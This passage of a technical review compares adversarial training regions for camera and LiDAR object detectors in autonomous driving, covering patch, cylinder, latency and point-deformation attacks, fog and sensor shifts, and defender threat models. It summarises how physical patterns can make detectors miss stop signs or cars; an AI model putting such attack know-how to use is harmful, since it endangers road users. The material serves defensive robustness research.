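This is a concern for the fusion study's version of box-only training, which perturbs only cars. Extending the mask to every class would be easy. PBCAT does this with all 80 COCO classes, which may be one reason its protection against patches also extended to clothing.

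AdROD avoids the choice of region. For each video frame, it uses random numbers to generate up to ten slightly different detectors, rearranges the pixels differently for each one and combines their results. A pattern that fools one detector may not fool the others, and the attacker can't know which ones will run. When Wu, Guo and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything except the random numbers, the attack's success rate on stop signs rose only from 19.5% to 25.7%. Running ten detectors all the time takes about 13 times as long as running one, so the team also built a version that starts them only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

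### Patterns beside the object

The methods so far protect the object's surface or its immediate area. An attacker may find it easier to put something next to the object than to alter it.

In *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) placed a pattern outside the bounding box of a stop sign. On 500 test photographs from COCO, YOLOv3 missed the sign in up to 66.6% of cases and YOLOv5 in up to 58.6%. In a driving simulator, YOLOv3 missed the sign for 59% of a nine-second approach when the pattern was just below it, and never missed it without the pattern. A printed version also worked on a real sign at close range, but it stopped working at viewing angles of around 50 degrees.

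A box mask would set all of these changes to zero in training. Lin and colleagues don't report how adversarially trained detectors perform against them, so it is unknown whether robustness on the object would carry over to the area around it. Box-only training could even worsen the problem if it makes a detector rely more on the background, as the linear model predicts.

The pattern doesn't have to be close to the object either. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2020), Saha and colleagues showed that a patch that overlaps no object of interest can make YOLO miss a whole class of objects. They also found that limiting a detector's use of context during training makes it more robust to such patches. This method differs from perturbing the background, but both are meant to reduce the influence of distant pixels on what the detector finds.

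#### An object next to a car

In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested BEVDet, a detector that estimates 3D boxes from six cameras, against a simulated patterned cylinder. The cylinder is about two metres tall and stands beside a vehicle without touching it. They also tested a plain grey cylinder in the same place to separate the effect of the pattern from that of blocking the view.

They then repeated the test on an adversarially trained BEVDet. They replaced 10% of the training data with images altered by PGD at a budget of 8/255 and fine-tuned the detector for two passes through the data. These are the mAP scores:

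| Detector | No cylinder | Grey cylinder | Patterned cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.309 | 0.275 | 0.160 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.284 | 0.251 | 0.176 |

The trained detector still lost 30% of its mAP when the pattern replaced the grey surface, compared with 42% for the undefended one. Li, Xiang and colleagues conclude that their attack can bypass simple defences. That is fair, but the whole-image training helped a little, since the trained detector scored higher under attack even though it started lower.

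The experiment is weaker evidence of how well whole-image training can work, because two passes with 10% altered data is very light training compared with the recipes that worked for 2D detectors. But the team designed the attack pattern to fool the undefended detector, and a pattern designed for the trained detector would probably do more damage.

The cylinder's effect faded slowly with distance. A pattern designed for a distance of half a metre lowered the undefended detector's mAP by 42% at 10 centimetres and by 36% at 3 metres, compared with a grey cylinder in the same place. When cylinders were placed at random in the scene, one patterned cylinder lowered mAP by 19% and ten lowered it by 84%. The boxes in a box mask would therefore need a margin of several metres to cover this threat, and on a busy street that would include most of the road.

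### False boxes in the background

Some attacks don't try to hide anything. They make the detector report a huge number of objects that aren't there, which slows it down.

In a car, this delay may be as dangerous as a missed detection. It occurs after the neural network has finished. Many detectors produce several candidate boxes for each object, then remove duplicates by comparing the boxes with one another, a step called non-maximum suppression. When there are many boxes, the time this step takes grows with the square of their number, so ten times as many boxes take about a hundred times as long.

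Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Underload*, found that these false boxes appear mostly in the background. Making a detector see an object in an empty area takes a smaller change than making it see an extra one on top of a real object. Their defence therefore trains with the reverse of a box mask, perturbing the background and protecting an area over each object. They choose the perturbation, within a budget of 1/255, to raise the part of the loss that measures whether a box holds any object.

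They compared this background-attentive training with two methods that perturb the whole image. One is Zhang and Wang's, and the other targets the same part of the loss as background-attentive training. The table gives YOLOv5 mAP scores on everyday photographs from Pascal VOC and driving scenes from BDD. The columns for attacked images show each method's lowest score across three latency attacks.

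| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | BDD, clean | BDD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 73.3 | 4.5 | 50.7 | 4.7 |
| Whole image, Zhang and Wang's method | 57.7 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| Whole image, same loss | 55.9 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 24.5 |
| Background only | 68.9 | 50.3 | 34.6 | 25.1 |

On VOC, perturbing only the area outside the objects during training gave 13 points higher clean mAP than perturbing the whole image with the same loss, and slightly better results under attack. On the driving scenes in BDD, the advantage almost disappeared, probably because the objects are small, so a mask that excludes them still covers almost the whole image.

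The defence also restored the detector's speed. The attacks had cut it to 13 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles, but the adversarially trained detector ran at 43 frames per second.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the protected areas on VOC. Clean accuracy kept rising as the areas grew and the perturbation shrank. Accuracy under attack peaked when each protected area was about 90% of the object's size. A very small protected area gave worse results on both measures, although it let the attacker change more pixels in training.

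The fusion study's most consistent result is that box-only training gives better clean scores than whole-input training. On VOC, leaving out the *objects* had the same benefit, so the gain may come from perturbing less of the image rather than from sparing the background specifically. Comparing an object mask with a background mask at equal strength on the same detector would help test this, but neither study does so.

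The latency attacks in these experiments are digital rather than physical, since the attacker edits the image directly and may change any pixel. They still matter for a defender choosing a mask, because box-only training never shows the detector a perturbed background, where most of the false boxes appear. A defender could instead use a detector without non-maximum suppression. The researchers found that the running times of DETR and a faster relative, RT-DETR, hardly changed across images with up to 100 objects.

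### How close is a box mask to a physical attack?

The fusion study's box mask roughly matches the location of a physical attack on a car, but the study's perturbation budget is far from the strength of such an attack.

Take the same image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with one car in a box of 250 by 100 pixels. The table shows the largest perturbation that each kind of training allows, measured by Euclidean length in brightness steps:

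| Training | Pixels changed | Largest change per value | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion study, box | 25,000 | 2 | 548 |
| Fusion study, whole image | 1,000,000 | 2 | 3,464 |
| PBCAT, patch part | 2,900 | 64 | 5,970 |
| PBCAT, whole-image part | 1,000,000 | 4 | 6,928 |

The patch in PBCAT changes about an eighth as many pixels as the fusion study's box perturbation, but its perturbation vector is eleven times as long. A real printed patch can be stronger still. Measured by vector length, the faint box perturbation is further from a physical patch than the whole-image perturbation is.

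A network can respond very differently to a faint pattern and a bold one of the same length. Wu and colleagues' face classifier had learned to withstand changes of eight brightness steps in every pixel, but a patch on 5% of the image still fooled it about half the time. There is no obvious reason why a detector trained on changes of two steps inside a box would do better.

The box also doesn't match the object's shape. It includes road in its corners and can include parts of other cars in front. An outline of the object's visible surface would be more accurate, but few detection datasets provide one. The box also leaves out the signpost, the pavement and everything else that Lin and colleagues or Li, Xiang and colleagues would use.

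In one respect, a box perturbation is harder to withstand than a physical attack, because PGD computes a new perturbation for every image, while a printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles. The patch in Wu, Guo and colleagues' outdoor test, for example, failed completely at long range. Robustness to faint box perturbations could therefore help against printed patterns, but no published study seems to have measured how much.

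The fusion study's box results therefore don't show that box-only training protects against a patch on a car. The PBCAT experiments suggest that training need not be limited to either the box or the whole image. The most successful training against patterns on objects used both regions, with a strong perturbation in a few sensitive places and a faint one everywhere else.

A sticker barely moves the points that a LiDAR scanner records, so a physical attacker has to change the object's shape or add something to it. Shifting points inside a car's box by up to 0.3 metres is therefore closer to what such an attacker could do than changing pixels by two brightness steps, although the attacker couldn't move each point independently.

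## Does the region matter for LiDAR detectors facing fog, damaged cars or new sensors?

No study seems to have trained one LiDAR detector on perturbed boxes and another on perturbed whole scans, then compared them in fog, on damaged cars or with a new sensor. In separate studies, deforming only cars helped detectors trained on German data find American and crashed cars, and perturbing every point helped a detector find cars in fog, but only as part of a larger scheme that also used clean data.

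The most informative experiments kept the region fixed and changed something else, such as how many cars to deform. Those changes could turn a gain into a large loss. The scores below are average precision from 0 to 100 unless stated otherwise.

### Deforming cars along the laser beam

Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021), in *3D-VField*, wanted detectors to recognise cars with shapes missing from the training data. Their method learns a small set of deformations once and reuses them on every car:

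1. Fill a car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 arrows, 20 centimetres apart. Each arrow sets how far, and in which direction, nearby points move.
2. Scale the grid to fit each car in the training data, move the car's points and run a trained detector on the result.
3. Adjust the arrows to make the detector less confident, and repeat over the whole dataset.
4. Freeze the arrows and train a new detector, deforming one randomly chosen car in each scene.

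Step 3 minimises the sum of −IoU · log(1 − s) over all predicted boxes whose confidence s is above 0.1, where IoU is measured against the true box. A box with an IoU of 0.8 adds 1.84 to the sum at a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.55 at a confidence of 0.5. The arrows therefore mostly attack boxes that are both confident and well placed.

Constraints on the deformations keep the cars plausible. Each point can move only along the laser beam that produced it, because the scanner sends each pulse in a known direction and a dented door changes only the distance it measures. Each point also follows a weighted average of its two nearest arrows, which keeps surfaces smooth. The arrows can extend at most 30 centimetres along each axis. Lehner and colleagues learned separate grids for 12 viewing angles, with six versions of each.

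This is a box mask, since everything inside the car's box moves, including bits of road. It isn't adversarial training in the strict sense, because the deformations stay fixed while the new detector learns.

The team trained detectors on KITTI and tested them without further training on Waymo's data from American streets and on CrashD, a dataset they made with a driving simulator. CrashD contains 46,936 cars, half of them damaged. Each damaged car also appears repaired in the same place, so the difference between a detector's scores on the two versions comes from the damage. The "rare" cars are old models and a sports car.

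| Detector and training | KITTI | Waymo | CrashD, normal undamaged | CrashD, normal damaged | CrashD, rare damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, standard | 77.1 | 40.9 | 65.2 | 43.7 | 22.5 |
| PointPillars, each point shifted freely | 76.9 | 39.9 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 23.7 |
| PointPillars, a tenth of the car's points removed | 76.9 | 40.3 | 66.5 | 48.9 | 28.1 |
| PointPillars, 3D-VField | 77.1 | 44.6 | 68.0 | 52.9 | 30.4 |
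| Part-A², standard | 79.2 | 49.8 | 83.1 | 63.3 | 52.3 |
| Part-A², 3D-VField | 79.3 | 56.1 | 88.8 | 73.8 | 61.3 |

3D-VField improved every score on unfamiliar cars without lowering the score on KITTI. A third detector, SECOND, gained only about one point on Waymo.

All the altered versions changed one car per scene, so the region can't explain the differences between them. Shifting each point freely hid 95.9% of cars from the undefended detector, compared with 63.4% for the constrained deformations, but training on this attack lowered the Waymo score. Lehner and colleagues argue that such strong attacks make cars unrecognisable, so a detector learns nothing useful from them.

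CrashD is severely limited as a test of region because its scenes contain only cars and the ground of an empty car park, so it can't test how a detector copes with an unfamiliar background. Much of the gain on CrashD came from fewer false detections. On normal, undamaged cars, the number of boxes that matched no car, even at an IoU threshold of 0.1, fell from 4,069 to 419.

### The same region with different settings

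Lehner and colleagues also varied their method while still perturbing only the boxes of cars. These are the results for PointPillars:

| Version | KITTI | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| No deformation | 77.1 | 40.9 |
| Full method, one car per scene | 77.1 | 44.6 |
| Random arrows with both constraints | 76.4 | 41.6 |
| Learned arrows without either constraint | 76.8 | 41.0 |
| Learned arrows with only the beam constraint | 76.4 | 41.0 |
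| One grid for all viewing angles | 77.3 | 40.4 |
| Half of the cars in each scene | 76.3 | 39.6 |
| Every car | 59.3 | 32.8 |

Deforming every car during training lowered the KITTI score by 18 points and the Waymo score by 8. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to the detector never seeing a normal car. Wang and colleagues' box-only training on LiDAR shifted points in every car by the same maximum of 30 centimetres, so a shortage of normal cars may be one reason it lowered the clean score.

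The gain on Waymo depends on getting several settings right, since no other version beat standard training by more than 0.8 points. The team doesn't report repeated training runs, so the gain could be due to chance. This is less likely because Part-A² gained more than six points using arrows learned against PointPillars.

Raising the limit to 40 or 60 centimetres made the deformations stronger as attacks but lowered average precision on KITTI by 1% and 1.7%.

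Learning the deformations, rather than using random ones, mattered much more for resisting attacks. Training with learned deformations cut the share of cars that such an attack could hide to 21.8%, from 63.4%, while training with random ones cut it only to 60.0%.

### Moving to a different sensor

A new scanner can produce a denser or sparser point cloud and measure the brightness of the returning light, called intensity, differently. In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023), Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues extended their method to intensity and to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every point.

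They trained a segmentation network called Cylinder3D on German data from a scanner with 64 laser beams. Waymo's point clouds are about 50% denser than that, while those of nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, come from a scanner with 32 beams. The scores are IoU from 0 to 100, calculated over points instead of boxes:

| Training | German data, all classes | Waymo, all classes | Waymo, cars | nuScenes, all classes | nuScenes, cars |
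|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with intensity | 64.4 | 29.4 | 72.1 | 30.0 | 66.0 |
| Deformed cars, with intensity | 63.9 | 37.7 | 82.4 | 31.6 | 71.9 |
| Standard, without intensity | 59.2 | 37.4 | 63.7 | 32.1 | 56.2 |
| Deformed cars, without intensity | 59.4 | 40.4 | 70.7 | 34.3 | 63.1 |

Deforming cars improved the results on both new sensors. But removing intensity from the standard network raised its Waymo average by 8 points, almost exactly as much as deforming cars did. Much of the gain in the average may therefore come from the network relying less on intensity, which differs between scanners. The gain on cars looks more general, because it was 6 to 10 points with or without intensity.

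Perturbing one class can also worsen results for another. On the German data, the IoU for bicycles fell from 47.2 to 33.4 when the network trained on deformed cars with intensity.

Lehner and colleagues make one rough comparison between changing objects and changing whole scans. They compare their method, which deforms cars, with an earlier one that processes the entire point cloud and uses data from the target sensor. On Waymo, with two classes, deforming cars improved on standard training by 22%, while the whole-cloud method improved on it by 12%. On nuScenes, with ten classes, the improvements were 8.5% and 13%. Lehner and colleagues suggest that changing the whole cloud helps with every class, whereas deforming cars mainly helps with cars. That seems plausible, but the two methods started from different networks and the whole-cloud method isn't adversarial.

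### Changing the size of objects

American cars tend to be larger than German ones, which seems to explain much of the difficulty of transferring detectors from KITTI to Waymo. Rescaling KITTI's cars to the average size in Waymo raised PointPillars' score on Waymo from 40.9 to 49.3, more than twice the gain from 3D-VField. Combining rescaling with 3D-VField gave 51.3. However, a defender may not know the average car size in the new setting in advance.

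*ScAR* (Lu and Radha, 2023) trains a detector to handle objects of different sizes. It scales each object's points together with its labelled box and leaves the background unchanged. Object sizes in KITTI, Waymo and nuScenes cluster around an average, so the method uses scaling factors that spread the sizes evenly. It uses no gradients and doesn't search for the worst change to each object.

Enlarging every object in the KITTI test data by 20% cut the average precision of the SECOND detector from 75.0 to 19.4. Geometry explains part of the drop. If a detector finds the centre of a car but predicts the usual size, the IoU is 1/1.2³, or 0.58, which is below the threshold of 0.7. With a 10% enlargement, the IoU would be 0.75, which is still above the threshold.

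After training on sizes within 40% of the average, SECOND scored 75.5 on normal objects and 75.6 on enlarged ones. The protection weakened quickly outside the training range. A detector trained on sizes within 20% of the average found only 21.8% of objects that were 40% larger, while the one trained on the wider range found 66.2%.

Lu and Radha tested only changes in size, not fog or a move from one dataset to another. Their results show that changing only the objects can prepare a detector for a specific shift with little loss of performance on clean data. They don't show whether perturbing the background as well would help or hurt.

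### Perturbing every point to prepare for fog

Fog can affect any part of a scan. Droplets reflect some of each laser pulse, and if their reflection is stronger than the object's, the scanner records a point much too close. In simulations, these false points form a ring around the scanner.

Batten and Lomuscio (2025), in *Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training*, imitate this effect with little computation. They pick faint, distant points and move each one along its beam to roughly the distance of the ring. Then they adversarially perturb every point in the scan, recomputing the perturbation during training. Each coordinate can change by at most 0.1% of its value, so a point 20 metres ahead can move forwards or backwards by at most 2 centimetres.

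Their detector, PointRCNN, first separates object points from background points and proposes boxes, then refines the boxes. The attack targets only the first stage. They trained on 3,469 scans recorded in clear weather and tested on 1,732 recorded in real fog. These are the scores at medium difficulty:

| Training | Cars, clear | Cars, fog | Pedestrians, fog | Cyclists, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
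| Standard | 69.4 | 40.0 | 17.5 | 21.0 |
| False fog points only | 70.4 | 36.6 | 17.4 | 16.6 |
| Adversarial perturbation only | 67.0 | 34.3 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| Both | 68.1 | 36.3 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Both, mixed with clean data | 72.8 | 45.1 | 30.4 | 19.9 |
| Simulated fog only | 30.8 | 31.9 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Simulated fog, mixed with clean data | 69.7 | 43.3 | 24.2 | 18.9 |

Adversarial training alone made the detector worse at finding cars and cyclists in fog. It seemed to help with pedestrians, but that result is unreliable because the detector scored 17.6 on pedestrians rated easy, below the 19.5 of standard training and far below its own score on harder ones. Adding the false fog points improved pedestrian detection at all three levels of difficulty.

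Mixing in clean data gave the best results for cars and pedestrians, though not for cyclists. On cars in fog, the mixture beat standard training by 5 points and training on simulated fog by almost 2. But Batten and Lomuscio didn't test a mix of clean data and the false fog points alone, so the adversarial step may have contributed little to the gain on cars.

They suggest that attacking all points, with perturbations that keep adapting, stops the detector from overfitting to fog. Simulated fog seemed to cause this overfitting, since a detector trained on it alone found cars slightly better in fog than in clear weather. However, they didn't test a version that attacks only the points inside boxes, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from attacking all the points. Simulated fog also alters every scan heavily, whereas their method moves a small fraction of the points a long way and the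 rest by centimetres.

Their other explanation is that a larger attack space keeps the detector from converging. Performance was best when the attack could not change intensity. Training with adversarial perturbation on top of simulated fog gave a score for cars of only 22.2 in clear weather and 19.7 in fog. They attribute these low scores to a task too hard to learn in 50 passes through the data, which would be underfitting.

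A box mask gives the attacker far fewer points to move, so it should do worse if attacking every point prevents overfitting, and better if a large attack space hinders learning.

The best perturbation budget also differed between classes and was smaller for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars, probably because pedestrians and cyclists are smaller and usually farther from the scanner. A box mask would make it easy to give each class its own budget.

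### Whole-cloud training against attacks

Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, adversarially trained eight detectors on KITTI. They used three attacks, none confined to bounding boxes. One can move every point, another removes the 2% of points that affect the loss most, and the third adds 164 points near the most sensitive ones. For the attack that moves points, they trained with a single step and shifts of up to 5 centimetres, and tested with 40 steps and shifts of up to 10 centimetres.

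They also tried training on clean and attacked scans together, giving more weight to whichever has the higher loss. The method first turns the two losses into shares that add up to 1:

p_clean = e^(−L_clean) / (e^(−L_clean) + e^(−L_adv)), and p_adv = 1 − p_clean

Each loss then gets a weight proportional to 0.5 − (1 − p)² ln p, where p is that loss's share. If the clean loss is 1 and the attacked loss is 2, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and their weights are about 30% and 70%.

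The table shows mAP for three of the detectors:

| Detector and attack | Clean: standard | Clean: adversarial | Clean: mixed | Attacked: standard | Attacked: adversarial | Attacked: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, points moved | 72.6 | 70.9 | 72.3 | 10.5 | 38.4 | 35.2 |
| 3DSSD, points moved | 71.5 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 13.6 | 34.7 | 31.8 |
| SECOND, points moved | 69.6 | 65.6 | 70.4 | 49.3 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
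| PointRCNN, points added | 72.6 | 36.9 | 63.1 | 56.8 | 30.4 | 54.5 |
| 3DSSD, points added | 71.5 | 36.0 | 54.7 | 59.2 | 36.0 | 53.5 |

Training on moved points raised all eight detectors' scores under attack. Clean mAP fell by 1 to 4 points for seven of them and rose by 2 for the other. Wang and colleagues' training on the whole point cloud lowered clean mAP on Waymo by about a sixth, but it allowed points to move six times as far.

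SECOND scored 85.0 under attack but only 65.6 on clean scans, so the attacked score can't be a sign of strong robustness. The trained detector may have learned to locate objects from the perturbation, which depends on the true boxes. SECOND also groups points into small cells, called voxels, before processing them, and Zhang and colleagues found that regrouping the points after an attack could undo its effect. Perturbations computed on a segmentation network hurt the undefended SECOND more than those computed on SECOND itself, which suggests that the direct attack was weak. The scores for PointRCNN and 3DSSD are more trustworthy because these detectors process points directly.

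Adversarial training on scans with added points halved the clean scores of PointRCNN and 3DSSD and left both less robust to that attack than standard training did. Wang and colleagues saw the same failure in early fusion, but these two detectors do not use a camera. Only these two of the eight detectors failed this way. Mixing clean scans into the training data repaired most of the damage, though both remained slightly less robust than with standard training.

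Zhang and colleagues then tested mixed training on simulated snow, missing laser beams, missing parts of objects, errors in distance and interference from other scanners. They report that it consistently beat standard training. When SECOND trained on a mixture of clean scans and scans with points removed, it gained 3.1 points with missing beams and 3.6 with missing parts of objects, but only 0.9 in snow. They don't compare this with removing points at random, so the gains may not depend on choosing the points adversarially.

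### How newer detectors compare

Most of these experiments used detectors designed between 2018 and 2020. Accuracy has improved a great deal since then, but robustness to attacks has not. In the 2026 benchmark by Chandorkar and colleagues, PointPillars has an mAP of 35.9 on clean nuScenes data, while FocalFormer3D, a recent detector with a transformer, has 70.5.

In the benchmark, which uses attacks designed for LiDAR, voxel-based detectors are more vulnerable to moved points than detectors based on pillars (vertical columns). Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result. An attack that moved points left SECOND, a voxel detector, with 71% of its clean score but PointPillars with only 7%. This is another reason to doubt the high scores of voxel detectors in their study.

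Moving points also did the most damage to CenterPoint, a voxel detector, lowering its average precision for cars on nuScenes by 65.5%, compared with 15.1% for removing points and 3.9% for adding them. No one seems to have tested whether deforming cars would help FocalFormer3D as much as it helped PointPillars.

### Is the region responsible for the differences?

The studies differ in too many ways to credit their results to the region:

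| Study | Points perturbed in training | Largest change | What stays clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehner and colleagues | One car's box per scene | 30 cm along each axis, before the beam constraint | Other cars and the background |
| Lu and Radha | Objects | 20% or 40% from the average size | The background |
| Batten and Lomuscio | Every point | 0.1% of each coordinate, plus false fog points | Whole scans, in the mixed version |
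| Zhang and colleagues, points moved | Every point | 5 cm | Whole scans, in the mixed version |
| Wang and colleagues | Every point, or the boxes of all cars | 30 cm | Nothing, or everything outside car boxes |

The share of clean data is the best-supported alternative explanation. With the region fixed at car boxes, deforming every car instead of one per scene lowered the Waymo score by 12 points. Adding clean data raised the score for cars in fog by 9 points when the region was fixed at the whole scan. Plausibility constraints also mattered, because 3D-VField lost nearly all of its gain on Waymo without them. The evidence on budget is weaker because no study varied it widely and then tested on a natural shift.

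It may still make sense to match the region perturbed in training to the expected shift, because damage changes only the car's own points, whereas fog or a new sensor changes the whole scan. But 3D-VField's success on Waymo and nuScenes shows that deforming cars can help even when the rest of the scan changes too.

Researchers could test whether the region matters by training PointRCNN three times on the same mixture of clean and perturbed scans, perturbing only the points inside boxes, only the background points or every point. They would then test all three detectors in real fog, on CrashD and on Waymo. The attacks would also need to have the same Euclidean length. About 7% of a KITTI scene's points lie inside boxes, so shifting those points by up to 2 centimetres is equivalent in Euclidean length to shifting every point by up to about half a centimetre.

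## How should a defender choose what to train against?

A defender has to choose one attack for training and another for testing. The test attack should cover whatever a real attacker could do to the system, but the training attack doesn't need to be realistic as long as it produces a detector that does well in those tests. Wang and colleagues connect these choices by suggesting that whole-image training fails because its attacker is unrealistically strong. They call for research into threat models made specifically for defence, but researchers disagree about what those should look like.

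### The case for realistic attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defences study a game that no real attacker plays. In this game, the attacker receives a random image from the test data and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations and sorted them by what the attacker may submit:

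| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A copy that people can't tell from the original | They found no convincing one |
| Any altered version that keeps the content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

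Papers on faint perturbations usually use stop signs as their example. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which works from every angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Cars have to cope with fallen signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists faint perturbations but does worse on ordinary signs.

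Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) report in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers use simple tactics. Among 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial ones, which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also describes this case in its taxonomy of attacks. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient attacks as impractical and most defences against them as not worthwhile.

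Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when a defence is worth its cost. Suppose that attackers alter a share p of all inputs. A normal model has accuracy A on the rest and fails on every altered input. A robust model has accuracy A − z on both. If an ordinary error costs cₙ and an error under attack costs cₐ, the two models are equally good when

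cₐ p (A − z) = cₙ (1 − p) z

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents under attack, and the right side is the harm from its additional errors on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = pA. A model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks on 1% of its inputs can then lose at most 0.95 points of ordinary accuracy before robust training does more harm than good.

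On KITTI, early fusion lost 14% of its clean mAP after whole-image camera training and 8% after box-only training. Treating mAP as accuracy gives a rough sense of scale. If attackers alter one input in 10,000, an error under attack must be about 1,600 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify whole-image training, and about 840 times as harmful to justify box-only training. The real thresholds would be higher, because the formula assumes that attacks do no harm to the robust model.

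Raff and colleagues advise most companies against using robust models, except where a successful attack does far more damage than an ordinary error. A car that fails to detect another car could be such a case.

One weakness of the realistic approach is that attackers adapt. They may crop and blur because that still works, so their current methods are a poor guide to what they would do against a better defence.

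### The case for a simple bound

Limiting the change to each pixel to ε lets researchers state the problem exactly and search for attacks automatically. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend such problems in a position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They call robustness within such a bound necessary but not sufficient for security, and note that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. They argue that if researchers can't make progress on clearly defined problems, there is little hope for vaguer ones.

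Their main concern is language models, where progress is hard to measure because attacks have no natural bound and people still find better attacks than automated search does. Researchers who replace the pixel bound with realistic stickers face a milder version of this problem. They have to decide how large the stickers are, where they go and how they are printed, and two groups that decide differently can't compare their results.

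With this bound, the defender also doesn't have to assume where in the image an attack will fall. A detector that withstood every whole-image perturbation at ε = 2 would withstand faint changes to the car, the road and the sky. But the bound covers only faint changes, so the detector would have no such guarantee against a bold sticker, as the tests with patches on faces showed.

Robustness to whole-image perturbations is necessary only when the attacker can edit the whole image. A car's detector could be secure against every adversarial sticker and still fail if someone changed each pixel of the sky, but that change requires access to the car's computer.

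The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Rando and colleagues accept both real security and scientific understanding as reasons for research, and ask authors to say which one they are pursuing. Raff and colleagues want more realistic benchmarks but see separate value in "lab" threat models. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide, adds that robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy misses, since people easily handle changes that reduce a network to guessing. A defender protecting a particular detector, though, should use realistic tests to choose what to train against. The simple bound is mainly useful for finding out why a defence fails.

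### A training mask is not a test mask

NIST's taxonomy states that stronger attacks in training make a model more resilient. The fusion study seems to contradict this, but an attack can be made stronger in two ways. Taking more PGD steps finds worse perturbations within the same set, which usually helps. Extending the mask from the boxes to the whole image enlarges the set, which can make the task too hard to learn or deprive the detector of useful evidence.

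Because real training is imperfect, the attack a defender expects isn't always the best one to train on, as the joint-sensor experiments showed. A defender can therefore try several training masks and keep whichever works best, as with a learning rate.

The test mask is different because it reflects an assumption about what the attacker can change. Testing only inside the boxes assumes that the attacker can't change anything outside them. If a box-trained detector does well in that test alone, the defender still doesn't know whether it would withstand an adversarial poster behind a car.

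When a defender tries several masks, one may perform best by luck or because it suits the test attack. The defender should therefore choose between masks on validation scenes and reserve at least one kind of attack for the final test. NIST similarly advises researchers to try to break their own defences, because a defence must also withstand unforeseen attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of the nine defences it examined from a single conference, which shows how badly weaker testing can mislead. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) fear that research on language models is repeating this history.

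### Training on several attacks

A defender who expects several kinds of attack can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compare two ways of doing so. If S₁ to Sₙ are the sets of perturbations that the attacks allow, the training objectives are

- worst case: min over θ of E[ maxₖ max over δ in Sₖ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
- average: min over θ of E[ (1/n) Σₖ max over δ in Sₖ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

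A defender can train on whichever attack does the most damage to each image, or on all attacks equally. Both strategies run every attack on every image, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) samples from the attacks instead. Sampling them with equal probability has the same objective as training on all of them equally, but each step takes only as much computation as one attack.

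#### The price of covering more

Tramèr and Boneh prove that some attacks can't be resisted together, using an example from Tsipras and colleagues with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. A faint attack on every feature reverses the weak ones but hardly affects the strong one. A concentrated attack, whose changes may add up to 2, can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but the same total change to the weak features lowers their sum only from about 300 to 298. A classifier is therefore open to the concentrated attack if it relies on the strong feature, and to the faint attack if it relies on the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

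Real images are kinder. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used a faint attack of up to 4/255 per value and a concentrated one that limits the sum of all changes. The table gives accuracy when the attacker picks the worse attack for each image:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Faint attack only | 16.4 |
| Concentrated attack only | 53.1 |
| Average of both | 59.4 |
| Worst case of both | 61.1 |
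| Best possible if there were no trade-off | 66.2 |

Training against both attacks therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and the drop was usually 5 to 10 points across the experiments. The classifiers trained on both attacks got every training image right, so the drop appeared only on new images. More training data might reduce it.

Later work tries to balance the attacks better. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) adjusts the weight of each attack during training and reports better results than earlier methods. For detectors, the best evidence comes from the 2026 benchmark, where a mixture of two attacks gave the best all-round protection, and from PBCAT, which adds a patch and a faint perturbation to the same image.

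#### What this means for masks

If a box attack and a whole-image attack differ only in their masks, training on the worst case of the two adds nothing to training on the whole-image attack. At equal budgets, the whole-image attack can make any change the box attack can, so it is always the worst case. Worst-case training on both makes sense when the box attack has a larger budget, because then neither attack includes the other. For example, if the boxes cover 5% of the image and every pixel matters equally to a linear model, ε = 8 in the boxes does as much damage as ε = 0.4 everywhere. Averaging the two losses changes the objective even at equal budgets, because it gives box attacks half of the weight.

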